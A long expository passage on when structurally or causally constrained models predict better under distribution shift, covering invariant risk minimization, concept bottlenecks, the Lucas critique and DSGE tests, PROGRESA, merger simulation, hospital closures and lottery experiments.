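Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, showed that the method often fails to recover the right predictor. They consider data with invariant features and environmental features, whose relation to the label varies between environments. In the linear case, the method generally recovers the right predictor only if there are more training environments than environmental features. With fewer, some combination of environmental features is equally useful in every training environment, and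 a model that uses it has a lower training error than the correct one. For example, if the backgrounds of photographs vary in fifty independent ways and each country is one environment, photographs from ten countries are far too few.

The non-linear case is worse. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses the environmental features except on inputs close to the training environments. It agrees with the ideal predictor on all but a tiny fraction of the training data, so it incurs almost no penalty. In a sufficiently different environment it behaves like an ordinary model, and if the old correlations reverse strongly enough, it gets almost every case wrong. This proves that a bad solution can score almost perfectly, but not that training would find it.

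Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, showed that the practical version of invariant risk minimization can fail with only two binary inputs. The first input matches the label 90 percent of the time in every environment. The second matches it 80 and 75 percent of the time in the two training environments, but only 10 percent in the test environment. The exact version of the method ignores the second input and has a test loss of 0.18, compared with 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.38 for the practical version. More data would not help, because these losses are calculated from the exact distributions. The practical version's penalty tests only whether rescaling the predictions would improve them, and a predictor that still relies on the second input can pass that test.

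These failures support using human-specified variables, because a person who knows that pasture is irrelevant to whether an animal is a cow supplies information that a few environments may not contain. Methods in this family have also not consistently beaten ordinary training on benchmarks.

### The two links in a bottleneck

In a concept bottleneck, the network g computes estimates Ĉ of the named variables from the input X. Anything that Ĉ reveals about the outcome must already be in X, so

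I(Y; Ĉ) ≤ I(Y; X)

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. This is the *data-processing inequality*. For squared error, the price of the bottleneck is exactly

E[(E[Y | X] − E[Y | Ĉ])²]

if both models make the best possible use of what they receive. The price is zero when the named variables keep everything in the image that matters for the outcome, and it can never be negative. So with unlimited data a bottleneck can at best tie with an unconstrained model in the training conditions.

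With limited data, the constrained model can be more accurate than the unconstrained one, because the labels for the named variables give the network extra information during training. The inequality also applies only to estimates that come from the image, so correcting the concepts can sometimes raise accuracy above the unconstrained model's.

Robustness depends on two separate links. If C is the true value of the named variables and f is the network that predicts from them, then

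|Y − f(Ĉ)| ≤ |Y − f(C)| + |f(C) − f(Ĉ)|

The term |Y − f(C)| stays small if the relation between the named variables and the outcome is stable. The term |f(C) − f(Ĉ)| stays small if g still recognises the named variables in new images. Concept correction removes only the second term.

Suppose a single yes-or-no feature predicts the diagnosis correctly 90 percent of the time, and g identifies the feature correctly 95 percent of the time. If the two kinds of mistake are independent, the model is right in 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 of cases, or 86 percent. The second term counts the cases where two mistakes cancel out. If a new scanner reduces g's accuracy to 70 percent, the model's accuracy falls to 66 percent, even though the feature still predicts the diagnosis 90 percent of the time. If g's accuracy stays at 95 percent but the feature now predicts the diagnosis only 60 percent of the time,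 the model's accuracy is 59 percent.

People usually choose named variables because they expect their link to the outcome to be stable. Bone spurs, for example, should indicate arthritis in any hospital. But g is an ordinary network that learns from pixels, and it may learn to recognise bone spurs by a scanner quirk that accompanied them in training. The bottleneck would then have moved the problem of unstable correlations from predicting the outcome to predicting the named variables.

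Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, reach similar conditions for causal features that nobody has named. They assume that the image reveals the causal feature well enough to predict the label, that the label depends on that feature in the same way everywhere, and that the training data cover all the feature's possible values. They say the network's internal representation must also keep all the image's information about that feature. A bottleneck that leaves out a relevant variable can violate this condition.

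### What voids the guarantee

Missing causes are probably the most common problem. Rothenhäusler and colleagues give an example with a hidden variable H that affects both the input and the outcome:

X = A + H + noise

Y = X + 2H + noise

The causal coefficient of X is 1, but ordinary regression gives about 1.67, because X partly stands in for H. *Causal Regularization* (Janzing, 2019) stresses that this gap remains even with infinite data. Shrinking the coefficients towards zero, a standard remedy for overfitting, can bring them closer to the causal ones, but only under assumptions so strong that Janzing asks readers not to quote the result without stating them.

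Knowing the true causal coefficient protects against shifts in X, but not against shifts in H. If H shifts by 2 and A is zero, these equations give the causal coefficient a mean squared error of 21, against 10.3 for ordinary regression. Rothenhäusler and colleagues also report a lower error for ordinary regression than for the causal coefficient, for shifts of every size in a hidden variable.

A cause measured with noise may be no more stable a predictor than an effect. If an input acquires random measurement error after training, the mean squared error rises by the variance of that error times the square of the input's coefficient. In the break-even example, the causal predictor puts all its weight on X1, so measurement error with a variance of 1 in X1 raises its mean squared error from 1 to 2. The model that averages both inputs goes only from 0.5 to 0.75. If the noise was already there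 in training, the regression coefficient on the measured X1 falls from 1 to 1/2. A shift of d in the true X1 then adds d²/4 to the mean squared error, exactly the penalty that the causal predictor was supposed to avoid.

Mechanism shift reverses the example's conclusion. Suppose Y rises by m for reasons unrelated to X1, as when a disease becomes more severe at every level of exposure. The causal predictor misses the whole change, so its error is 1 + m². X2 is an effect of Y and rises with it, just as symptoms reflect changes in a disease that its known causes don't explain. The model that uses both inputs therefore has an error of only 0.5 + m²/4. With m = 2, the errors are 5 and 1.5.

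Finally, people may choose the wrong variables. If a modeller mistakes X2 for the cause of Y and leaves out X1, the mean squared error is 0.67 in the training conditions and grows by 0.44 × d² when X2 shifts by d. This constrained model is worse than the unconstrained one both in the training conditions and after a shift of any size.

Kühne and colleagues encountered a milder version of this mistake in an experiment with a light tunnel, a laboratory device with a coloured lamp and several light sensors. They tried to predict a quantity derived from one sensor's readings while an opponent tampered with other sensors. A causal diagram based on partial information about the device implied that only the lamp's colour settings were safe to use. But the sensors' readings were related in ways the diagram ruled out, perhaps because background light reached all of them. Before any tampering, a model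 that followed the diagram was less accurate than one that also used two sensors the opponent left alone. The model that used every sensor did worst under strong tampering. A method that used data from three training environments and no diagram selected the colour settings and the two untouched sensors.

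## The macroeconomic record

Sergi recounts that in 1979 Lucas and Sargent conceded that their objections would matter less if the old macroeconomic models had kept stable parameters while policy changed. A good test began that October, when the Federal Reserve, under its new chairman Paul Volcker, changed its procedures and began to fight inflation much harder. Economists have since had trouble finding the breaks that Lucas predicted in reduced-form equations, but they have found several in the structural models they built as replacements.

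### How much policy changed

Economists often summarise the Fed's behaviour with a *Taylor rule*, named after John Taylor. Leaving out a constant, it is

interest rate = a × inflation + b × output gap

The output gap is the percentage by which output exceeds the level the economy can sustain. The coefficient a, which is how many percentage points the interest rate rises for each one-point rise in inflation, is especially important. If a is below 1, the interest rate rises by less than inflation does, so borrowing becomes cheaper in real terms and inflation tends to rise further.

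In *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models* (2002), Rudebusch compared three pairs of estimates. One pair is from Taylor, another is from Richard Clarida, Jordi Galí and Mark Gertler, and Rudebusch calculated the third from a similar rule.

| Estimates | Period | Response to inflation (a) | Response to output gap (b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | 1960–1979 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| Taylor | 1987–1997 | 1.53 | 0.77 |
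| Clarida, Galí and Gertler | 1960–1979 | 0.86 | 0.34 |
| Clarida, Galí and Gertler | 1979–1996 | 2.62 | 0.83 |
| Rudebusch | 1966–1980 | 1.46 | 1.03 |
| Rudebusch | 1980–1996 | 1.88 | 0.46 |

By Taylor's estimates, the Fed responded to a five-point rise in inflation by raising interest rates about 4 points in the 1960s and 1970s, and more than 7.5 points after 1987. All three pairs of estimates show a stronger response in the later period, but they differ on whether *a*, the rise in interest rates per point of inflation, was below 1 in the earlier one.

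### Did the forecasting equations break?

Estrella and Fuhrer (1999), in *Are “Deep” Parameters Stable?*, tested two kinds of small model on American data from 1966 to 1997. The backward-looking model, the kind Lucas criticised, predicts inflation from the previous four quarters of inflation and the output gap, and predicts the output gap from its own past and the real interest rate. The forward-looking model is structural. Its equations describe firms and households that plan ahead, so inflation and output this quarter depend on what people expect for next quarter. A version of the forward-looking model in which shocks persist from one quarter to the next fit the data better.

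They estimated each model on data up to the third quarter of 1979, then used it to predict every quarter to the end of 1997, one quarter ahead. The correlations between predicted and actual values were as follows:

| Model | Inflation, 1966–79 | Inflation, 1979–97 | Output gap, 1966–79 | Output gap, 1979–97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backward-looking | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Forward-looking, persistent shocks | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.11 |

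By this measure, the structural model predicted much less accurately than the backward-looking model and was also less robust. Correlation ignores constant errors, but counting them would not improve the structural model's results, because it consistently overpredicted both inflation and output after 1980. The backward-looking model's predictions of the output gap also shifted in level, but they still tracked its movements closely.

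Estrella and Fuhrer then tested whether the coefficients had changed in 1979, while allowing the policy rule to change. The p-value for the backward-looking model was 0.35, so a difference at least that large would arise 35 percent of the time if the coefficients had stayed the same. The p-value for the forward-looking model was 0.0015 with persistent shocks and far below one in a billion without them. The result without persistent shocks came entirely from the constants in the equations. Average inflation and output had shifted, and this version of the model explained so little else that a change in its other coefficients would have been hard to detect.

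The backward-looking model did not pass every test. When Estrella and Fuhrer searched for a break at any date, they found one in 1983, with a p-value of 0.019. Correcting for the small sample also raised the forward-looking model's p-value from 0.0015 to 0.11 in the version with persistent shocks. The tests had trouble detecting the change in the Fed's behaviour, which most economists accept. In the simpler form of the Fed's policy rule, one test for a break in 1979 gave a p-value of 0.046 and another gave 0.198. Failure to find other changes in these data is therefore weak evidence that there were none.

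### Why a break would be hard to see

Rudebusch measured how often such tests would detect a real break. He simulated economies in which people look ahead and know the Fed's rule, so the Lucas critique is true by construction. Each economy ran for 30 years under one of the earlier rules, then 30 years under the matching later one. He assumed people understood the new rule at once. He fitted the backward-looking equations to the simulated data and applied a *Chow test*, which compares one set of coefficients for the whole period with separate sets for the two halves. He repeated this 5,000 times for each combination of economy and rules.

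At the usual threshold, the test finds a break in about 5 percent of samples even when nothing has changed. The table gives the range of detection rates across the three pairs of rules and the two equations. The last column shows the range if output responds about twice as strongly to interest rates as Rudebusch's data suggest.

| How forward-looking people are | Breaks detected | With output more sensitive to interest rates |
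|---|---|---|
| Modestly | 5–9% | 5–18% |
| Very | 6–16% | 7–45% |
| Extremely | 4–8% | 4–12% |

The median rate in the middle column is about 6 percent, barely more than the rate of false alarms. So a failure to reject stability is almost worthless as evidence that the coefficients stayed the same. If the test detects 6 percent of real breaks and raises a false alarm 5 percent of the time, a negative result multiplies the odds of a break by 0.94/0.95, or 0.99. (The rates are lower for the extremely forward-looking economy because it returns to normal so quickly after a shock that the policy rule makes little difference.)

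Rudebusch draws another conclusion, which is that the changes are hard to detect because they are small. A simpler version of his model shows why. In its output equation, the coefficient on the previous period's inflation is

β(1 − m·a) / (1 − k·n + β·m·b)

Here β is the sensitivity of output to the real interest rate, k is the persistence of output, and m and n are the weights people put on expected interest rates and expected output. With β = 0.1, k = 0.95, m = 0.5, n = 0.1 and b = 0.5, raising a from 1.1 to 2.5 changes the coefficient from 0.05 to −0.03. The sign reverses, as in Haavelmo's example of the banks, but for an extra five points of inflation, the output gaps predicted with the old and new coefficients differ by only about 0.4 points. In the wage example, the coefficient fell from 0.9 to 0.2 because the whole relation between inflation and wages depended on expectations. Here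 a new rule changes expectations a great deal, but people respond only weakly to them.

This is a reason to trust a reduced-form model for policies similar to past ones, if Rudebusch's simulated economies resemble the real one. He warns that a model that held up through past policy changes may still be unsuitable for analysing rules unlike those already tried, which are often the ones policymakers most want to study.

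His simulations also leave out the effects of a weak response to inflation. His model is unstable when the inflation coefficient *a* is below 1, so he raised the early estimates of 0.81 and 0.86 to 1.1, and raised the matching later ones by a similar proportion. In *The Lucas critique and the stability of empirical models*, Lubik and Surico (2010) instead modelled the weak response directly. If people come to expect inflation and the Fed responds weakly, the real interest rate falls, spending rises and the expected inflation occurs. The economy then has many possible paths, and fluctuates more than under a strict rule.

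In their simulations, the change in policy altered both the reduced-form coefficients and the size of the errors, but the Chow test assumes that errors are equally large in both periods. Surico and Lubik, in *The Empirical Relevance of the Lucas Critique*, an earlier version of the same study, found that changes in error size severely bias the test statistics downwards, so the test misses real breaks. Once they allowed for this, they found that the Lucas critique mattered in both simulated and actual data. The apparent stability of the forecasting equations therefore depends partly on the choice of test.

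### Stability with rational expectations

British data present a similar puzzle. In 1992 Carlo Favero and David Hendry found a break in the rule that governed the money supply but none in the demand for money, although their demand equation included expected inflation. They concluded that people's expectations could not be rational. Farmer (2002), in *Why Does Data Reject the Lucas Critique?*, accepts the finding for the sake of argument but disputes the conclusion. In his example, the price level p depends on the price people expect next period and on the money supply m (both in logarithms):

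p = α × expected next p + βm + shock

Each period's money supply is μ times the previous one, plus a shock, so μ represents policy. If αμ is less than 1, the model has a single stable solution, in which the coefficient on money is β/(1 − αμ). A change in μ therefore changes the reduced form, as Lucas said. But the model can also have many solutions. In these, rearranging the same equation gives

next p = (p − βm − shock)/α + unpredictable error

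The policy parameter μ has dropped out, so this relation survives a change in policy even though everyone's expectations are rational. Farmer acknowledges that simple models with many solutions often need odd features, such as a downward-sloping supply curve. A reduced form could also stay stable because people learn slowly about new policies. These explanations have different implications for the next change in policy. If people are slow to learn, the old equation will fail once they catch up.

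### Did the structural parameters stay fixed?

In *How Structural Are Structural Parameters?*, Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez (2008) tested this on a DSGE model similar to those central banks use, with 184 quarters of US data. They let a parameter drift over time and assumed that people in the model understood the drift and took it into account.

The Fed's estimated response to inflation was only slightly above 1 from the 1950s to the early 1970s. It rose sharply after Volcker's appointment, reached 6 in one quarter of the early 1980s, and then declined slowly. This drift represents a change in policy, so it is not a problem for the model, but drift in the parameters that describe firms and workers is more worrying.

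The model assumes *Calvo pricing*. Each quarter a firm has a fixed probability θ of being unable to choose a new price, so on average it waits 1/(1 − θ) quarters between choices, or four quarters if θ is 0.75. Many models treat θ as a permanent feature of the economy. Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez found that the wait shortened as inflation rose in the late 1960s and the 1970s, and lengthened as inflation fell in the 1980s and 1990s. This is plausible, since a firm that leaves its price alone loses more when other prices are rising fast. But it means that θ is partly a response to inflation, and so to policy, which makes the structural model's own parameter subject to the Lucas critique.

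In *Comment on "How Structural Are Structural Parameters?"*, Cogley (2008) questions this reading. For computational reasons, the study let only one parameter drift at a time, so it held the policy rule fixed whenever θ or another pricing parameter could change. If the rule changed in 1979, and this altered how long bursts of inflation lasted, the model could fit the data only by moving a pricing parameter. The estimated drift in that parameter would then reflect the change in the policy rule.

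Cogley and Argia Sbordone had instead let the Fed's long-run inflation target drift while keeping the pricing parameters constant. The coefficients of their Phillips curve depend on both, so they change as the target drifts, much as the wage coefficient b × ρ changed with the persistence of inflation. They estimated the pricing parameters from five representative years between 1961 and the early 2000s. The resulting inflation forecasts had a correlation of 0.979 with those of a vector autoregression whose coefficients could drift freely. The estimates also implied that the median price lasts 4.1 months, close to the 4.4 months that Mark Bils and Peter Klenow had found in data on individual prices.

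That agreement with separate evidence is a good sign, because Cogley and Sbordone did not use the individual prices to estimate their model. It suggests that a few well-chosen parameters may have stayed fixed while policy changed. But Cogley considers the question open. He stresses that if a model is wrong in any respect, its estimated parameters are whatever values make it fit best, and they may all move after a change in policy. Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez accept that drift may come from a badly specified model. They suggest, for example, that changes in θ might reflect energy prices, which their model omits. They also warn that their estimates are imprecise and that they did not allow the size of the shocks to vary. Whether a parameter moves because the model is wrong or because people have changed, it is unreliable for predicting the effect of a new policy.

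### Swapping the data series

McDonald and Shalizi (2022), in *Empirical Macroeconomics and DSGE Modeling in Statistical Perspective*, ran a blunter test on a DSGE model that Frank Smets and Rafael Wouters published in 2007 and that many economists use as a baseline. The model describes seven series, including output, inflation, wages and hours worked. McDonald and Shalizi deliberately mixed up the series, giving the model, for instance, hours worked in place of inflation and investment in place of hours worked.

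A vector autoregression would forecast equally well if its data series were swapped, because it treats them all alike. A structural model should do much worse, since each variable has its own role. *Your Favorite DSGE Sucks* (Shalizi, 2022) draws a comparison with a predator-prey model, which should fit badly if someone enters the hares as predators and the lynxes as prey.

There are 5,039 ways to assign the seven series wrongly. McDonald and Shalizi estimated the model on each, using the first 200 quarters of data from 1956, and then forecast the remaining 51, through the end of 2018. About 38 percent of the wrong assignments had a lower average error than the right assignment on one measure, and 51 percent did on another. On the second measure, the right assignment scored 1.39 and the best wrong one 0.53. Always predicting a series' average would score about 1.

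The right assignment did fit the training data better than all 5,039 wrong ones when the measure of fit included the modellers' prior assumptions about the parameters. But economists chose those assumptions for the correctly labelled series, which gave it an advantage. The test years were also unusual because they included the 2008–09 recession, after which the model kept predicting a strong recovery that never came. A mislabelled version that happened to predict smaller movements could do well in those years without capturing anything about the economy. Even so, a model that represented the economy's structure accurately should not predict less accurately than so many scrambled versions of itself.

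In another test, McDonald and Shalizi simulated data from the model and tried to recover its parameters. Forecasts stopped improving after about 100 years of data. Even with 275 years, some estimates were far from the true values, including the response of labour supply to wages, which was about 93 percent too low. So even if the model described the economy exactly, the available data could not determine some of the parameters that are supposed to make the model structural. This also makes drift harder to interpret, because estimates from short periods may differ a great deal even when the true parameters are constant.

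All these numbers are provisional. In December 2022 Shalizi added a notice that bugs in the code had affected every numerical result in the paper, and no corrected figures had appeared there by July 2026. He remains confident of the general pattern because an older DSGE model, run with standard software, behaved similarly.

### Which models forecast better?

Defenders of DSGE models often say that forecasts matter less because the models are meant for analysing policy. McDonald and Shalizi reply that a model which captures the causal structure and can predict the effects of interventions should also predict well when nobody intervenes. The causal predictor in the break-even example lost accuracy only because it discarded a useful symptom. A DSGE model is meant to describe all its variables together, so a correct one with well-estimated parameters should not lose accuracy in this way. Poor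 forecasts are therefore evidence against a DSGE model, though they don't prove that its predictions about policy are wrong.

The forecasting record is mixed. McDonald and Shalizi regard vector autoregressions as much better at forecasting than DSGE models, and cite a 2010 study in which Rochelle Edge and Refet Gürkaynak found that DSGE models predicted poorly. Edge and Gürkaynak suggested that central banks might be responsible, because if a bank offsets every predictable movement in inflation, only unpredictable ones remain and even a correct model will forecast badly. But Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez cite a good forecasting record for DSGE models at the European Central Bank, even compared with its staff's judgement.

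*Do DSGE Models Forecast More Accurately Out-of-Sample than VAR Models?* (Gürkaynak, Kisacikoglu and Rossi, 2013) compared the Smets–Wouters model with several reduced-form models, using only the data available at the time of each forecast. No method was best overall. For output growth, simple autoregressions, which predict a series from its own past, tended to be most accurate at short horizons and the DSGE model at long ones. For inflation, the reverse was true. The rankings also changed over time. The structural constraint has therefore sometimes reduced accuracy in ordinary forecasting and sometimes improved it. These comparisons can't show which model would better predict the effects of a new policy, because they mostly measure accuracy under policies already in force.

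### Theory as a prior

A forecaster can use a theory without imposing it completely. In 2004 Marco Del Negro and Frank Schorfheide proposed a vector autoregression that starts from a DSGE model and departs from it where the data contradict it. In effect, they generate artificial data from the DSGE model, add them to the real data and estimate the autoregression on both. The theory acts as a *prior*, an initial assumption that enough evidence can override.

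If there are λ artificial observations for each real one, and both kinds vary equally, the estimate of a single coefficient is

(estimate from real data + λ × value implied by theory) / (1 + λ)

Suppose the estimate from the data alone is 0.8 and the theory implies 0.2. With λ = 0.5 the combined estimate is 0.6, and with λ = 2 it is 0.4. At λ = 0 the theory has no influence, while a very large λ imposes it almost completely. The forecaster can choose the λ that best accounts for the data. Anchor regression makes a similar compromise.

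But past data may not contain the information needed to choose λ for a new policy. In the wage example, the theory fit the data until the central bank changed its rule, so every λ would have fit the old data equally well, even though the choice of λ matters a great deal under the new rule.

### A neural network with economic components

Philippe Goulet Coulombe imposed a different kind of soft constraint in *A Neural Phillips Curve and a Deep Output Gap* (2022). His neural network sorts a large set of economic indicators into groups and passes each group through its own sub-network, which produces one component of inflation, such as the contribution of expectations or of the output gap. The forecast is the sum of these components. Theory determines the components and how they combine, and the network learns how to calculate them.

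This design is close to a concept bottleneck, except that nobody observes the output gap or can supply its true value, whereas a radiologist can label bone spurs on an X-ray. Concept correction is therefore impossible. The network's "output gap" has that meaning only because of the indicators that feed into it and its place in the sum, and it could still absorb other influences on inflation that move with those indicators.

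Goulet Coulombe trained the network only on earlier data and found that it captured the sharp rise in American inflation in 2021. In the network's estimates, the rise came first from expectations and then from a strongly positive output gap, which was estimated from signs of a tight economy other than unemployment and GDP. This is encouraging because conditions after the pandemic differed greatly from those in the training data. But he published the work in early 2022, when the rise was already well known, and that knowledge could have influenced how he designed the network. A single episode also isn't enough to separate the benefit of the named components from the benefits of the larger set of indicators and the network's ability to learn non-linear relations.

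## Economic models tested against experiments, hospital closures and new populations

Macroeconomists have few policy changes to learn from, and no second economy in which policy stayed the same. But researchers who study individual choices can fit a model to thousands of decisions made before a change and test it on thousands made afterwards. Structural models have done better in these tests than in macroeconomics, but mainly when the change put people in situations that the earlier data hardly covered.

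### Predicting the effect of something new

In the late 1990s, the Mexican government's PROGRESA programme began paying poor rural families to keep their children in school. The government randomly chose which of 506 villages would get the payments first. In *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico* (2006), Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin used this experiment to test a structural model. They estimated the model from households that had not received the payments, predicted the payments' effect on school attendance, and compared their predictions with the experimental results.

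Data without a subsidy can be informative because a child who goes to school gives up a wage. Let y be the income of the rest of the household, w the wage the child could earn and τ the subsidy. If s is 1 when the child attends school and 0 when the child works, the household can spend

y + w(1 − s) + τs = (y + τ) + (w − τ)(1 − s)

The right-hand side describes a household with no subsidy, an income of y + τ and a child wage of w − τ. Suppose a family has 100 pesos a week, the child could earn 20 and the subsidy is 5. The family should make the same choice as an unsubsidised family with 105 pesos whose child could earn 15. Incomes and wages differ between households, so the old data contain families like that. Todd and Wolpin's model was much more detailed and followed parents' decisions about schooling and having more children over many years, but it also used differences in child wages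 to infer the response to a subsidy.

The predicted effects tracked the experimental ones. A reduced-form model with the subsidy as an input could not have made a prediction, because the subsidy was zero for every household in the data. Todd and Wolpin also used their model to look for a better subsidy. Most children already attended the early grades, and the model implied that moving money from those grades to later ones would raise average schooling by more, at about the same cost. The experiment could not test that claim. The comparison between predicted and experimental effects was also not blind, because other researchers had already published evaluations of the programme.

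Daniel McFadden's forecast for BART, the rail system that opened in the San Francisco Bay Area in the 1970s, is an older success of the same kind. He modelled how commuters chose among the existing ways to travel based on features such as time and cost. Those features also describe a new train, so he could predict its share of commuters, which past shares for cars and buses alone could not provide. His model predicted that 6.3 percent of commuters would use BART, and 6.2 percent did. The official forecast had been 15 percent.

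### Mergers

Competition authorities face a similar problem, because they have to judge a merger before it happens. In a *merger simulation*, the analyst estimates demand, including how many customers switch products when a price rises. The analyst also makes an assumption about how firms set prices, usually that each maximises its own profit given its rivals' prices. The analyst then gives the merging firms a single owner and solves for the new prices. These tend to be higher, because the owner no longer loses a sale when a customer switches between two of its own products.

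Merger simulation has a mixed record of predicting prices. Craig Peters's *Evaluating the Performance of Merger Simulation* (2006) applied it to five American airline mergers of the 1980s and found that it did not generally forecast the later fares accurately. Peters attributed much of the error to changes in costs or in how the airlines competed, both of which the simulation held fixed. *Does Merger Simulation Work?* (2016), by Jonas Björnerstedt and Frank Verboven, got better results for a merger of two painkiller sellers in Sweden. The merging firms raised their prices by about 40 percent, and the simulations predicted this increase correctly or were moderately too low. But they also wrongly predicted that the smaller firm would raise its prices more than the larger one, and they underestimated how much rival firms would raise theirs.

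A merger simulation therefore relies on more things staying the same than a forecast of school attendance does. Customers' preferences may well stay the same after a merger, but the simulation also assumes that the firms keep competing in the same way, and a merger can change how they compete.

### Six hospital closures

Raval and colleagues compared a structural model with machine learning, which none of these tests did. They used the records of patients who lived near six hospitals that natural disasters had closed. They fitted each model to admissions from before the disaster, excluded the period immediately around it, and scored the model on later admissions. Each model's prediction was the hospital with the highest estimated probability.

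A naive rule, which predicts that every patient will choose the most popular hospital in the area, was right for 29 percent of choices on average, compared with 40 percent for the economic model and 46 percent for the best machine learning models, random forests and gradient boosting. A *random forest* averages many decision trees, each fitted to a random resample of the patients. *Gradient boosting* adds trees one at a time, fitting each new tree mainly to the patients whose choices the earlier trees got wrong. A regularised logit was close behind. It uses the same choice formula as the economic model, but an algorithm selects the terms from a very large set of combinations of hospital, zip code, diagnosis and other characteristics.

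The results varied a great deal between hospitals (all figures are percentages):

| Closed hospital | Disaster | Its earlier share of local patients | Naive rule correct | Economic model correct | Random forest correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sumter Regional, Georgia | Tornado, 2007 | 50 | 46.2 | 61.5 | 62.8 |
| Coney Island, New York | Storm, 2012 | 18 | 33.1 | 33.6 | 37.0 |
| St. John's, Los Angeles area | Earthquake, 1994 | 17 | 20.0 | 31.9 | 38.0 |
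| Bellevue, New York | Storm, 2012 | 11 | 32.6 | 40.5 | 46.7 |
| Moore, Oklahoma | Tornado, 2013 | 11 | 19.6 | 29.5 | 48.1 |
| NYU Langone, New York | Storm, 2012 | 9 | 19.7 | 40.4 | 45.9 |

Without Moore, the random forest's average lead falls from 7 percentage points to 4.5. At Coney Island, the economic model barely improved on the naive rule.

Raval and colleagues also measured in-domain accuracy by holding back a fifth of the admissions from before each disaster. On this sample, the random forest made 24 percent more correct predictions than the economic model, and gradient boosting made 25 percent more. After the closures, both leads were 20.5 percent. The economic model was therefore less accurate both before and after the closures, although the gap narrowed a little. The same two methods were best in both periods, so an ordinary held-out sample would have been a good guide to which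 model to use.

That comparison includes many patients who would never have gone to the closed hospital, so its closure changed little for them. Raval and colleagues therefore sorted patients by how often similar people had used that hospital. The table shows how many more correct predictions, in percent, each method made than the economic model. The fixed groups are the simple shares by zip code, severity, age and diagnosis.

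| Similar patients who had used the closed hospital | Random forest | Gradient boosting | Single decision tree | Fixed groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | +23.9 | +24.1 | +19.2 | +8.2 |
| 10–30% | +19.9 | +20.2 | +13.6 | +6.4 |
| Over 30% | +12.3 | +11.7 | +3.1 | −7.5 |

The lead was also smaller among people who had been patients at the closed hospital. For the four hospitals where records allowed this check, the three best machine learning methods were 14 to 16 percent ahead among all patients, but only 6 to 7 percent ahead among former patients.

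At Sumter, which had treated half of all local patients, the order reversed for those most affected. In groups where more than half had used the hospital, gradient boosting made 4 to 5 percent fewer correct predictions than the economic model. The random forest made about 1 percent fewer, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Across all of Sumter's patients, the economic model did slightly better than every machine learning method on a measure that scores the predicted probabilities for every hospital, not just the top choice.

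The reversal is small and comes from a single hospital. The pattern within Sumter is also uneven, with the random forest 13 percent ahead in groups where between 15 and 50 percent had used the hospital. The tornado may also have affected the result. It ran through Americus, where the hospital stood, and removing the town's two zip codes cuts the hospital's earlier share from 50 to 31 percent. Many of the patients who lost their usual hospital therefore lived in a town that had just been badly damaged, which may have changed their choices in other ways.

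### Why the lead shrank

When almost everyone in a group had used the closed hospital, the grouping models had little or sometimes no data on patients who went elsewhere. At Sumter, the single decision tree gave 538 patients a 100 percent chance of choosing the closed hospital, so Raval and colleagues had to substitute local averages.

To test whether small groups were the whole problem, Raval and colleagues used two more random forests, whose smallest permitted groups had 10 and 100 patients. The forest with larger groups did worse for patients whom the closure hardly affected, and no better for the rest. At Sumter it did much worse than the economic model. They concluded that the economic model improved relative to the forests because it was built with knowledge of the subject, namely that location matters to patients through travel time.

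They found further support when they combined the models, using weights that added up to 1 and best predicted patients' choices. The economic model's average weight was 2 percent before the disasters, 9 percent afterwards, and 18 percent among patients in groups where at least 30 percent had used the closed hospital. At Sumter, its weight rose from 11 percent to about half. The economic model therefore contained information that the others lacked, even where it was less accurate overall.

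But the regularised logit's weight also rose, from zero to 15 and then 20 percent, even though that model does not include travel time. Raval and colleagues have no explanation for this. It suggests that something besides knowledge about travel contributed, perhaps that the regularised logit had overfitted the earlier data less than the tree-based methods had. Their test of group size rules out one alternative to their explanation but doesn't show that theirs is correct.

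### Where the displaced patients went

Analysts of a hospital merger care more about total patient flows than about individual patients. Suppose an insurer is negotiating prices with hospital A. If most of A's patients would be happy to go to hospital B, the insurer can threaten to drop A from its network. If A and B merge, that threat becomes much weaker and prices are likely to rise. The Federal Trade Commission therefore uses the *diversion ratio*, the share of A's patients who would go to B if A were unavailable.

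A hospital closure shows the true diversion ratio, which is the share of the displaced patients who go to a given other hospital. In a companion paper, *Using Disaster Induced Closures to Evaluate Discrete Choice Models of Hospital Demand*, Raval, Rosenbaum and Wilson (2021) compared patient flows after the same six closures with the predictions of eight economic models that researchers and regulators had used. Every model underpredicted the large flows. For each 10-point rise in the observed diversion ratio, the shortfall grew by 3.5 to 4.3 points. The shortfall would therefore typically be 14 to 17 points larger for a hospital that took in 50 percent of the displaced patients than for one that took in 10 percent. Such errors make a merger between hospitals that are close substitutes look less harmful than it is.

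One likely reason is that the models let distaste for travel vary only with characteristics in the records, such as age and diagnosis. People who had chosen a nearby hospital probably disliked travelling more than others with the same recorded characteristics, so when it closed they went to the next nearest. Adding a *random coefficient*, which lets distaste for travel vary between otherwise similar patients, improved the predictions by 20 to 25 percent. Travel time was a sensible variable to include, but the standard models assumed that patients differed too little in how they responded to it.

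The models also omit doctors. After NYU Langone closed, many of its doctors moved to another hospital, and the models substantially underpredicted how many patients would go there. The theoretical guarantee for causal predictors doesn't hold when a cause like this is missing. The omission did little harm until the closure made doctors move.

### Lotteries in 44 subject pools

The most favourable evidence for structural models comes from tests on new populations. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2023) uses data from experiments in which people state the sure payment they consider as good as a lottery ticket. For example, someone might value an even chance of $10 or nothing at $4. The data cover 44 subject pools from 14 papers, and 30 of the pools come from a single study that covered 30 countries. Each pool contains between 72 and 8,906 answers.

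The simpler of the two economic models is *expected utility*. It assumes that people average the utility of the prizes, weighted by their probabilities, and it has one free parameter, for aversion to risk. *Cumulative prospect theory* adds two psychological ideas, that people may treat losses differently from gains and that they misjudge probabilities. It gives a lottery with prizes z₁ and z₂, where z₁ has probability p, the value

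w(p) × v(z₁) + (1 − w(p)) × v(z₂)

Here v(z) is z^α for gains and −(−z)^β for losses, and the weight on the first prize is

w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

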